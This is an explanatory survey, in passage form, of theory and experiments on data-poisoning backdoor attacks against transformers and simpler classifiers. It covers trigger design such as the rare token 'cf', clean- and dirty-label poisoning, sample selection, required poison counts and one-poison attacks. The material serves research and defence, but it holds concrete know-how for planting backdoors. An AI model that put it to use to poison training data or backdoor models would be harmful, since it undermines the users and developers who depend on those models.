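# When data-poisoning backdoors succeed in transformers: the theory, and why attack experiments have outpaced it

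## What is a backdoor attack, and what would a theory of it predict?

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then gives the output the attacker chose. Researchers have built backdoors into image classifiers, spam filters and chatbots, and the attacks often succeed. The theory is much less developed. In *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Wang and Arora (2025) wrote that a rigorous account of when and why such attacks succeed was still lacking. They studied transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

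The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and his co-authors imagined a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result if it scores well on held-out data. A malicious firm would try to keep that score high while making the network err on inputs with the trigger. In their first experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the triggered ones. In a second experiment, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The user's check cannot detect either backdoor, because no held-out image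 carries the trigger.

One example of a backdoor in text is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker picks the string "cf" as the trigger and wants any review containing it to be classified as positive. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, produced this behaviour in BERT, a widely used transformer for reading text. BERT gave a sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% chance of being positive, and 100% once "cf" was inserted in the middle. The trigger word has to be rare, since a common one would appear in innocent reviews and reveal the attack. Rarity also seems to make the attack more effective. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compares four trigger words on reviews from the film site IMDb, with poison in 5% of the training data. The attack was notably more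 successful with the least frequent word, "vigorous", than with the most frequent, "strong". Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used Biblical and Shakespearean prose styles and particular sentence structures, rather than specific words, as triggers in chat models.

An attacker can reach the same behaviour by three routes, and they call for different theories. In training-data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training examples and nothing else. In weight editing, a form of what NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly and passes the finished model on. In a prompt-based attack, the attacker leaves data and parameters alone and slips malicious worked examples into the text that the model reads when someone uses it. (The attacker in Kurita and colleagues distributes poisoned weights, so their experiment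 illustrates the trigger but not the first route.)

### What counts as success

Suppose the training set holds n reviews, and the attacker has inserted or altered m of them. These m reviews are the poisoned examples; m is the poison count and ρ = m/n is the poison fraction. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes negative reviews, inserts "cf" and relabels them positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts "cf" into reviews that really are positive and keeps their labels. Someone reading through the training data has a fair chance of noticing a harshly negative review with a positive label. Clean-label poison has no wrong labels to notice, but it is harder to make work.

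Two numbers measure the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model M labels correctly. For the attack success rate, take only the test reviews whose true label is negative, let g be the operation that inserts the trigger, and count:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of negative reviews } x \text{ with } M(g(x)) = \text{positive}}{\text{number of negative reviews}}$$

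A backdoor attack succeeds only when both the attack success rate and clean accuracy are high, because either is easy to achieve alone. A classifier that answers "positive" to every input has a perfect attack success rate, but any user would quickly notice the problem and stop using it. Excellent clean accuracy is possible without any backdoor, which is useless to the attacker.

The success rate also needs a baseline. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, measured how often Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, complied with harmful requests. With the trigger present, the rate was 90% after a BadNets-style attack, but it was already 83% in the original, unpoisoned model. The results show a strong backdoor only on another task, where the trigger should make the model refuse a harmless request and the same attack raised the rate from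 0.25% to 92%.

Theorists add one more quantity, the trigger strength α, which is the size of the trigger relative to the ordinary signal in the data. Wang and Arora represent each word by a vector and make the trigger vector α times as long as the vector that carries the true class. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, add α times a vector of length one to the whole input, so their α means little unless it is compared with the distance between the two classes. An attacker whose trigger is a word like "cf" cannot set α directly and can do little more than repeat the word or choose a different one.

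In Wang and Arora's experiments on synthetic data, an attack could fail because the trigger strength α was too low or because the amount of poison ρ was too high. With α = 4 and ρ = 0.1, the attack succeeded completely, and the model got every clean test input right and every triggered one wrong. With α = 1 and the same ρ, the trigger had no effect. With α = 4 and ρ = 0.4, the model still got every triggered input wrong, but its accuracy on clean inputs fell to 0.691.

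In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) trained BERT on two sets of film reviews, the single sentences of SST2 and the long reviews of IMDB. They used rare-word triggers such as "cf", clean labels and a poisoning rate of ρ = 2%. They either chose the reviews to poison at random or first trained a stand-in model and poisoned the target-class reviews that it rated least likely to belong to that class.

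| | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 19 | 234 |
| Training examples, n | 6,920 | 22,500 |
| Poison count, m (about) | 138 | 450 |
| Clean accuracy, random choice | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| Attack success, random choice | 0.931 | 0.065 |
| Attack success, choice by the rule | 0.995 | 0.939 |

Clean accuracy in the random runs barely changed from its unpoisoned values of 0.907 and 0.930. But at the same ρ, the same kind of trigger nearly always worked on one dataset and nearly always failed on the other, even though the second had three times as many poisoned reviews. The selection rule made the attack succeed on BERT. On RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, it didn't help the IMDB attack, which stayed near 0.05. A useful theory should be able to predict a table like this one, or at least in which column the attack will be hard.

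### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. A review of T tokens becomes a matrix X with T rows. The component that matters most here is the attention head. It multiplies each token's vector by one learned matrix, W_Q, to get a query, and by another, W_K, to get a key. The score between token i and token j, s_ij, is the inner product of i's query with j's key. The softmax function then converts scores into attention weights:

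$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights from any one token are positive and add up to 1, so tokens compete for a fixed budget. The head's output for token i is the average of all the token vectors, after multiplication by a third matrix W_V, with these weights. In one line, a head computes softmax(X W_Q W_K^⊤ X^⊤) X W_V. (Working models also divide the scores by a constant.)

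A trigger could exploit this by gaining a higher attention score than the other tokens. In a 20-token review where all scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.05. If training raises the score of "cf" by 4, its weight rises to 0.74, and the output is mostly "cf" whatever else the review contains. In the literature, token selection means attention weight concentrating on a few tokens in this way during training. In a 234-token review, the same advantage of 4 gives "cf" a weight of only 0.19, and it needs an advantage of about 6.5 to reach 0.74. This effect of length is consistent with the trouble on IMDB, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a better choice of poisoned reviews fixed the problem on BERT without shortening anything.

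A real model runs several heads in parallel in each layer, passes their output through a small network that processes each token separately, and sends the resulting vectors to the next layer. The usual version of BERT has twelve layers with twelve heads each. For classification, it uses the final vector of a special token at the front of the text. Wang and Arora use a model with one layer and one head, and append a learnable token for the same purpose.

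Training sets the matrices by gradient descent. The two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the model's output f(X) is its answer. A standard loss for one example is log(1 + e^{−z}), where z = y·f(X). This loss is large when the answer is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. Gradient descent repeatedly makes the small change in the parameters that lowers the average loss over all n examples fastest. Poisoned examples supply a fraction ρ of the terms in that average, but their share of the gradient can differ from ρ. This is because each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^z), which approaches zero as the model fits the example better.

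This is the main reason clean labels make the attacker's job harder. When a damning review is labeled positive, the model predicts the label poorly, so the review keeps changing the model's weights during training. "cf" is the one thing all such reviews share, so the model learns to associate it with the positive label. If an admiring review contains "cf", the model can already predict the positive label from the other words and has little need to learn the trigger. Kirci and Gursoy's selection rule finds positive reviews that look negative to a model, so that learning the trigger still improves the prediction.

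Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a very large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, someone trains it further for a particular job on a small dataset, such as labelled reviews. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. The film-review attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, while an attacker who edits public web pages targets the pretraining data.

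### Four kinds of theorem

People who ask for a theory of backdoors may want it to prove quite different things, and a proof of one can be mistaken for a proof of another.

The weakest kind of result is that a backdoor exists for some learner. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, set this up as a game. The attacker picks a target label, a way of stamping inputs that leaves their true class unchanged, and a number m, then draws m random examples of the other class, stamps them, relabels them and adds them to the training set. The attack works if, with high probability, the learner outputs a classifier that gives the target label to nearly all freshly stamped examples. The learner in their main results is idealised and returns some classifier with the fewest possible training errors. They prove that the attack works in a family of cases, and the m required there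 does not depend on the amount of clean data, so ρ can be arbitrarily small if m is large enough. An attacker can use such a theorem to decide which triggers are worth trying. The negative version is more useful to a defender, because it shows that the attack cannot meet its goal if no classifier in the class can both classify clean inputs accurately and give stamped ones the target label. But existence does not explain the difference between the two columns of the table above. A backdoored BERT for long reviews exists, since the selection rule produced one, yet training on randomly chosen poison did not find it.

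A second kind of theorem shows that training will produce the backdoor. It must analyze a specific training procedure on specific data, so it is harder to prove and covers much simpler models. Wang and Arora prove it for gradient descent on one attention head, provided that the trigger is strong enough but not too dominant. Flynn and colleagues study linear-type models whose loss has a single lowest point, so successful training can only end there, and they calculate separate quantities for clean accuracy and attack success. An attacker could use results like these to choose α and ρ, and a defender could use them to identify dangerous training conditions. A theorem of this kind might have predicted the failure on IMDB.

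Neither kind of result establishes the minimum amount of poison an attack needs. Theorems that favour the attacker show that a given amount is enough, but not that less would fail. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, prove that a single poisoned example can suffice for linear models and small two-layer networks. Any minimum above one for such models therefore requires extra conditions, such as a cap on α or a requirement of clean labels. Experiments, too, mostly show what is enough. For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. A failed attack is weak evidence of a minimum, because another attack with the same amount of poison may succeed. On IMDB, 450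 reviews chosen at random failed and 450 chosen with care succeeded. With a proven minimum for a given type of attack, an attacker would know the least poison they need, and a defender could work out how much unvetted data is tolerable against that type.

The strongest guarantee for a defender covers every attack that uses fewer than a stated number of poisoned examples, whatever the trigger and however the attacker chooses the examples. A training method with a proof of such a guarantee is called a certified defence. One design that NIST describes splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. The vote count then gives a minimum number of poisoned examples that any attack would need to change a given prediction. The guarantee applies only to models trained with the modified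 method, so it doesn't cover a BERT model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

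## When is a backdoor possible at all?

Manoj and Blum set up a game between an attacker and a learner and prove two theorems about whether a backdoor can exist, one favouring the attacker and one the defender. The task is classification with two labels, +1 and −1. Clean inputs come from a distribution D, and a true classifier h\* labels them all correctly. The learner picks from a fixed class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, which includes h\*. Each label must make up at least 2% of the data.

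In this framework, a trigger is a "patch function" that turns any input x into a stamped input patch(x) with the same true label, so h\*(patch(x)) = h\*(x) except perhaps on inputs with probability zero under D. Inserting "cf" into a hostile review qualifies because the review stays hostile. Requiring the same label rules out replacing the review with a glowing one, which would otherwise count as a backdoor. The trigger can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

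The attacker knows D and h\*. Each of the m poisoned examples is a random stamped input whose true label is −t but which carries the attacker's target label, t. For the attack to succeed, some classifier in H must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without a single error. The classifier ĥ that the learner returns must also satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = t \;\middle|\; h^*(x) = -t\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

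with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, however many clean examples there are. So 1 − ε is the attack success rate that the attacker wants, and δ is the risk of an unlucky draw that they accept.

The idealised learner minimises its training errors, so it finds a perfect fit whenever one exists. It may use any method to do this, so if several classifiers fit perfectly, the attack has to work whichever one it returns.

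### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum measure the room for a backdoor by the number of extra facts a class of classifiers can absorb without changing its answers on clean data. The class H can memorize k sets on top of h\* if there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier ĥ in H satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1.$$

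The memorization capacity is the largest such k. Each set must be able to take either label without changing the predictions on clean data, so the probability that clean data falls in the set must be zero. The sets are irrelevant to the task in this sense.

The only sets that matter for a backdoor are those a trigger can produce. Each allowed trigger gives one candidate set, made by stamping the trigger on every input with true label −t that clean data might contain. The two theorems count capacity over these candidate sets alone.

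The first theorem is that a capacity of at least one is sufficient. Some trigger then succeeds with a poison count of order

$$m \;\sim\; \frac{\mathrm{VC}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The VC dimension, VC(H), is a standard measure of how flexible a class H is. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. (The usual textbook bound also multiplies the VC term by log(1/ε).) The memorization capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, because if H can memorize k sets, taking one point from each gives k points that H can label in every way. Unlike the VC dimension, which depends only on H, the capacity also depends on the data and the true classifier, because it measures the flexibility left over after H has fit the original task.

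The proof has two steps. First, since the stamped set can be memorized, H contains a classifier that gives it the label t and agrees with h\* on clean data. A perfect fit therefore exists, so the classifier the learner returns must give all m poisoned examples the label t. The second step treats those m examples as a separate training set. A classifier that fails to output t on more than a fraction ε of stamped inputs would fit m random ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^{−εm}. If H contains N classifiers, the probability that any such classifier fits all m examples is at most N·e^{−εm}, which drops to δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. For a million classifiers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 369 poisoned examples. If H is infinite, the VC dimension takes the place of ln N.

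The second step does not depend on the amount of clean data. The same 369 examples are enough among a thousand clean ones, where ρ is 27%, and among a billion, where ρ is about 0.00004%. This holds only because the learner fits its training data perfectly. A learner that tolerated errors on 1% of its training data could ignore all 369 in the larger set with almost no effect on its training error. By the same argument, the learner is also accurate on clean data, provided that there are enough clean examples. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k triggers at once, each with its own target label, though log(k/δ) then replaces log(1/δ).

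The theorem also depends on the false labels, so it covers only dirty-label poisoning. If the attacker stamped inputs whose true label was already t and left the labels correct, h\* would fit the whole training set, and the learner could return h\*, which has no backdoor. An attacker with clean labels therefore has to rely on how the learner chooses among hypotheses that fit the training set perfectly.

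The second theorem is that a capacity of at least one is also necessary. Suppose the capacity is zero but an attack succeeds at every error level, however small. If clean data fell into the stamped set with probability p above zero, the backdoored classifier would mislabel nearly all of that data, so its clean error could not be much below p. Hence p must be zero. Because h\* labels this zero-probability set −t and the backdoored classifier labels it t, H can memorize the set, which contradicts a capacity of zero.

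The condition "at every error level" is strong, which makes the impossibility result narrower than it first looks. Suppose "cf" appears by chance in one clean review in a million. Clean data then overlaps the stamped set, so by the exact definition the trigger adds nothing to the capacity. Yet a classifier that calls every review with "cf" positive would misjudge at most one clean review in a million, and no user would notice. The theorem rules out backdoors whose errors can shrink to zero, but not slightly imperfect ones.

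### A linear classifier with unused directions

The clearest example is a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x and outputs its sign. Suppose inputs have d coordinates but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of s < d dimensions. For example, if a review is represented by its count of each word in the dictionary, the coordinate for any word that no clean review uses is zero in every clean review.

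Let u be a vector of length one at right angles to the subspace, and let the trigger add αu to the input. If B is the largest score, positive or negative, that the true weight vector w\* gives to any clean input, consider

$$\hat w = w^* + t\,\frac{2B}{\alpha}\,u.$$

Here w\* has no component outside the subspace, since such a component would do nothing on clean data. On a clean input, u·x = 0, so the score doesn't change. On a triggered input, the score becomes w\*·x + 2tB. The first term is at most B in size, so the sign is always t. In the review example, u is the coordinate for "cf". If no review scores beyond ±3, a weight that adds 6 to the score when "cf" appears makes every review containing it positive and leaves all other scores unchanged.

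There are d − s independent unused directions and a trigger can use any of them, so the capacity is at least d − s. Manoj and Blum prove a more general version in which fixed features of the input replace the raw coordinates. At least one feature must be zero on all clean data. The trigger must always push one of these unused features to the same side of zero, and leave the features that clean data uses unchanged.

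In this example the poison count is constant but can be very large. Linear classifiers over a dictionary of 10,000 words have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so for ε = 0.05 the bound is on the order of 200,000 poisoned reviews. The whole IMDB training set in Kirci and Gursoy's experiments had 22,500 reviews. A vanishing ρ is a practical threat only if there are many millions of clean reviews, or if the attack actually needs far fewer poisoned reviews than the bound.

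So far the attacker has had to know which directions are unused, but Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works when d is large enough. A random vector of length one in d dimensions has a component of length only about √(s/d) inside any given s-dimensional subspace. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that length is 0.1, so almost all of the vector lies outside the subspace. Let γ be the margin, the distance from the true decision boundary to the nearest clean input. If the component inside the subspace is shorter than γ, adding the random vector cannot move a clean input across the boundary. The trigger therefore leaves true labels unchanged, and the earlier argument applies.

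The original theorem requires d to be at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), lowers this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². Under either condition, the attacker does not need to know where the clean data lies, because a model with many more input dimensions than its data uses is vulnerable to nearly any direction the attacker picks.

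### Where the attack fails

Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a memorization capacity of zero if clean data fills a solid convex region on both sides of the true boundary. Any two such classifiers with different boundaries assign different labels to the points in a wedge of space. Part of that wedge lies inside the region, so clean data falls into it with positive probability, and any classifier other than the true one makes detectable errors.

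However, filling the input space with data does not protect a more flexible class of classifiers. Manoj and Blum take inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The true classifier switches label s times along the interval, and the learner may use up to d switches. Flipping the label of a single isolated point adds two switches, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Here the flexibility of the classifiers, rather than unused directions in the input, makes room for a backdoor. A matching trigger would have to send every input of one class to such a point, a much more drastic change than adding a word.

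A learner can also guard against backdoors by excluding some classifiers that fit the training data. Manoj and Blum limit the length of the weight vector to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, require each training example to score at least 1 on the correct side, and allow the trigger to move an input by at most γ. A backdoor would have to raise a score from −1 or lower to +1 or higher, a change of at least 2, but a move of length γ changes the score by at most ‖w‖·γ ≤ 1. So no permitted classifier can fit both the clean and the poisoned data once there is enough of each, and the learner is left with training errors that clean data alone would not have caused.

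This defeats the attacker's goal as defined, because no perfect fit exists, and the remaining errors are a warning. But it doesn't prove that the learned classifier ignores the trigger, and the protection disappears if the attacker can use a trigger much longer than the margin. Manoj and Blum also prove conditions under which a defender can detect poison more generally.

### One poisoned example

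A long trigger can also reduce the poison count drastically. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, an extended version of their paper on backdoors from one sample, replace the perfect fit with a training objective that people actually use. Their linear classifier minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i}\max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\right).$$

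The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises each example that does not score at least 1 on the side of its label, and C sets the balance between the two terms. This learner can leave a poisoned example unfitted if fitting it would increase the sum of the two terms.

The attacker draws a random direction u and adds a single example of length r, x_p = r·u, with the label +1. At test time the trigger adds B·x_p to the input, where B is a bound on the size of clean inputs' scores. The trigger strength is therefore α = B·r.

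To see how large r must be, suppose that training left x_p with a score below 1. At the minimum of the objective, w is C times a sum of the training examples that still incur a penalty, each multiplied by its label. The poisoned example contributes C·r² to its own score. Let R be the length of the longest clean input, and τ the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between u and any clean input. Each clean example can then lower the score of x_p by at most C·r·τ·R, and there are at most n of them. So the score of x_p is at least C·r² − C·n·r·τ·R, and this exceeds 1 whenever

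$$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right).$$

That contradicts the supposition, so a poisoned example this long always scores at least 1. The trigger then adds at least B to the score of any test input. No clean input scores below −B, so the model classifies every triggered input as positive.

The attacker needs to know R, n, C, B and the learning algorithm, but no individual training example. Earlier proofs that one poisoned example is enough assumed the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most data, so τ is small, and the attacker can calculate a value for it that holds with high probability without looking at the data.

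In linear regression, where the model predicts a number, the attacker gives the poisoned example the label B. The squared-error penalty weakens as the prediction approaches B, so the example has to be even longer. If the attacker accepts a shortfall of φ on the poisoned example, r must be roughly 2BnτR/φ when n is large. To push a test prediction to exactly B, the attacker must scale the trigger for each input, which requires access to the trained model's predictions. In the experiments, attackers who guessed these predictions from the labels did worse.

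The provable length grows in proportion to n, so it is extreme even for small datasets. Spambase, a standard spam-filtering dataset, gives about 2,000 training emails, each described by 57 numbers. There, τ must be about 0.5 to hold with 90% probability, so the formula requires a poisoned example around 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. Any check for outliers would find it, but Peinemann and colleagues leave detection out of their analysis. The bound is also a poor guide to the strength an attacker needs in practice, because its derivation assumes that all n clean examples counteract the poison as strongly as possible at the same time. In their experiment on Spambase, a single poisoned example no longer than the longest clean one was enough, and so was a trigger of ordinary length.

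If the attacker knows an unused direction, τ is zero along it and the requirement falls to r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the best linear model trained with the poison then gives the same output on every clean input as the best one trained without it. The weight vector splits into a part along u and a part at right angles to it. Clean data affects only the second part and the poisoned example only the first. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖w‖² is the sum of the two squared lengths, so training solves a separate problem for each part. The researchers checked this by adding a column of zeros to their datasets and using it as the attack direction. On 100 test inputs, the clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions to two decimal places.

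When clean data does use the attack direction, the guarantee is weaker. The error on clean data, measured against the best possible predictor, is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the learner's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. For n = 2,000, that factor is 1.0005. This limits the damage only if the learner does well on the mixture. The poisoned model can still differ from one trained on clean data, and in some of the experiments its clean accuracy was slightly lower. The bound also assumes that each training example is poisoned independently with probability 1/n, so about 37% of training sets would contain no poison.

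The extended paper covers ReLU networks as well as linear models. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. The proof requires very wide layers, no constant (bias) terms, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Peinemann and colleagues say their results are most relevant to the lazy regime, where a network's internal features barely change during training. Under these conditions, the network's output on a long enough poisoned example reaches at least 1 − φ at some point in training. A second theorem assumes that this output is still that high when training ends, and that the attacker knows a limit L on how fast the network's output changes near x_p.

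Without bias terms, multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the trigger adds c·x_p to an input x, then

$$f(x + c\,x_p) = c\,f\!\left(x_p + x/c\right) \ge c\,(1-\varphi) - LR.$$

When c is large, the clean input x is only a small disturbance to the poisoned example, so the output is positive for any x. In experiments on networks with three to five hidden layers, one poisoned example was enough for the trigger to work on every test input. For the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

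### From these models to transformers

The first theorem of Manoj and Blum holds for any class of classifiers, so H could in principle be all the settings of a transformer's weights. Large transformers very likely have the necessary capacity. A word like "cf" that never occurs in the clean data has its own learned vector, which training can alter without changing any prediction on clean data, and Kurita and colleagues' poisoned BERT is an example of suitable weights. The impossibility theorem is therefore little help to someone defending a transformer.

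The bound on the number of poisoned examples is too large to be useful for transformers. VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to a network's number of parameters, and BERT has about 110 million, so for ε = 0.05 the bound is billions of poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum note that arguments from VC dimension fail to explain why neural networks generalise. The bound does not depend on the amount of clean data, but this does not explain why 250 documents sufficed in Souly and colleagues' language models, because the proof requires a model that fits its training data perfectly, and pretraining does not fit every document perfectly.

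A common way to use a transformer is to freeze a pretrained model and train only a linear classifier on its final vector, which comes close to the linear case. In BERT, this vector has 768 numbers. The theorem for fixed features applies if the vector's component along some direction is exactly zero for all clean text and the trigger changes only that component. Real features are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. The one-poison result for linear classifiers needs neither, but the attack requires the poisoned text to produce a long enough final vector in a suitable direction, and an attacker who supplies text can't set that vector directly.

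The same difficulty is worse when the whole transformer is trained. The one-poison attack works by making a vector longer, but text comes from a fixed list of tokens, and transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. Attention also does not scale in proportion to its input, because multiplying every token vector by c multiplies the attention scores by c² before the softmax. An earlier version of Peinemann and colleagues' paper stated a general one-poison hypothesis, that an attacker with one poisoned example and limited knowledge can plant a backdoor that never fails and does not significantly harm clean performance. They have proved versions of it for linear models and for wide ReLU networks without bias terms. The hypothesis remains unproved for transformers and for learners in general.

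## How strong should a trigger be, and in which direction?

In Manoj and Blum's linear example, a trigger of any length works because clean data never varies along the trigger's direction, so a large weight there causes no errors on clean data. Most real data varies at least a little in every direction. Some clean inputs therefore slightly resemble triggered ones, and a large weight on the trigger's direction causes errors on them. Two groups of theorists have worked out what this implies for the attacker, and they agree about the best direction for a trigger but seem, at first, to disagree about the best length.

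### Separating triggered inputs from clean ones

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) analyse a trigger that adds a fixed vector αu to an input, where u has length one and gives the direction, and α sets the strength. Labels are 0 or 1. The attacker selects each training example with probability ρ, adds the trigger and sets the label to 0, whatever the true class. The attacker uses the same trigger at test time. The learner estimates the probability that an input has label 1, and its risk is the average gap between this estimate and the correct probability.

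Let R_clean be the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs and R_trig its risk on triggered inputs, where the attacker's target, always 0, is treated as the correct answer. An attack counts as successful if, as n grows, both risks shrink at least as fast as the risk of a model trained only on clean data, up to a constant factor. This is demanding because the risk on triggered inputs must keep falling along with the clean model's, but it still allows the poisoned model to have ten times the clean model's risk at every n.

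Let R_mix be the learner's risk on the data it actually receives, a mixture with a share ρ of triggered inputs. For gaps measured as absolute differences, the upper bounds are

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + H}{1-\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + H}{\rho}.$$

H is the probability that a clean input lies at least α/4 away from its class average along the direction u, taken for whichever class makes it larger. (The bounds also require α to be large enough if the trigger points from the average of class 0 towards that of class 1. A trigger at right angles to that line always meets this condition.)

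H accounts for the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. Where they overlap, the learner has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. If they never overlap, some predictor is right about both, and the only remaining error comes from the learner's failure to find it. The lower bounds confirm that overlap causes errors, because they contain a term proportional to the density of clean inputs near where the trigger moves class 1 inputs. This term is multiplied by ρ for clean inputs and by 1 − ρ for triggered inputs, so more poison shifts the unavoidable errors from triggered inputs to clean ones.

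The outcome therefore depends on the poison fraction, the trigger and the distribution of the clean data. For data with a normal distribution, the bounds give a required trigger strength. If s is the standard deviation of the clean data along u, H falls roughly like e^{−α²/(32s²)}. Suppose the clean model's risk falls like n^{−γ} for some positive γ. Then H keeps up with it once

$$\alpha^2 \ge 32\,\gamma\, s^2 \ln n.$$

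Wang and colleagues also prove that the attack fails if α² is below some smaller multiple of ln n. They argue that the best direction is the one with the smallest s, where clean inputs thin out fastest, because it minimises the bounds.

The logarithm grows slowly, so going from a thousand training examples to a million raises the required α by only about 41%. The logarithm appears because success is measured relative to a clean model that keeps improving as the training set grows. An attacker content with a 99% success rate does not need to keep lengthening the trigger.

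If s is zero, any positive α is enough. Wang and colleagues offer this to explain why image triggers can work even when people cannot see them, since images tend to vary very little in many directions. The explanation is only partial. A predictor that outputs 1 at a clean input and 0 a tiny distance away has to change very steeply in between, and steep functions usually take more data to learn. The theorem holds for a fixed trigger as n goes to infinity, and it assumes that the poisoned mixture is as easy to learn as clean data, up to a constant factor. It therefore can't be used to calculate how many examples a barely visible trigger needs.

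The same argument covers generative models, which produce outputs such as images or sentences. The attacker adds the trigger to an input and pairs it with an output of their choice. If clean inputs never vary along u, any trigger along u succeeds under the same assumptions. Wang and colleagues tried this on a translation transformer, using the word "Brunson" as the trigger to make the translation contain a fixed word. The attack worked more than 96% of the time, and a standard score of translation quality fell by 0.3%. The result fits the theorem, because a word that never occurs in clean text occupies an unused direction. But the support is weak, because they did not compare this trigger with one along a well-used direction.

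Their test of direction on artificial data has a different weakness. They drew 100 points from two round-ended clouds in the plane, poisoned 20% of them, and tested the trigger at five angles. Triggered inputs had the lowest error when the trigger pointed along the low-variance direction. But that direction was also at right angles to the line between the two classes, so either property could have produced the result.

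*Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from much the same group, has a more informal version of the idea. It studies kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. Its adaptability hypothesis is that an effective attack hardly changes predictions on the original data, provided that the poisoned examples lie far from that data. This is easy to see in a kernel method that gives distant examples little weight. Xian, Wang and colleagues extend the hypothesis to deep networks based on experiments with images. The hypothesis mainly concerns clean accuracy, and there might still be too few poisoned examples for the model to learn the backdoor, even if they lie far from the original data.

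### When poison is rare

The bound on R_trig has ρ in the denominator. With a fixed ρ of 5%, this multiplies the risk by 20, which stops mattering as n grows. With a fixed poison count m, the bound gets worse as clean data accumulates. Substituting ρ = m/n and a risk of n^{−γ}, and ignoring constants and the overlap H, gives

$$R_{\text{trig}} \lesssim \frac{n^{1-\gamma}}{m}.$$

This bound grows with n whenever γ is below 1. For flexible learners and inputs with d coordinates, a typical γ is 2/(d + 2), or 1/6 for d = 10. With a million training examples and m = 250, the bound is then about 400, which gives no information because the risk cannot exceed 1.

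The factor 1/ρ comes from the worst case the assumptions allow, in which all of the learner's error falls on triggered inputs.

Real networks do much better than the worst-case bound. Wang and colleagues poisoned varying shares of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a faint two-by-two-pixel patch. At ρ = 1%, the network gave 92% of triggered digits the attacker's label and classified 98% of clean digits correctly. If we use the error rate as the risk, the bound on the triggered error is about 200%, while the measured error was 8%. Using less poison did weaken the attack, which worked on only 41% of triggered digits at ρ = 0.1%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98% up to ρ = 50%, but fell to 42% at ρ = 99%.

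Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a vanishing ρ, and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote of the k closest training examples. If the attacker plants fewer than k/2 poisoned examples, clean examples can outvote them, however far the clean examples are from the input. This can't happen with Manoj and Blum's learner, because it must fit every poisoned example.

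### An exact answer for linear classifiers

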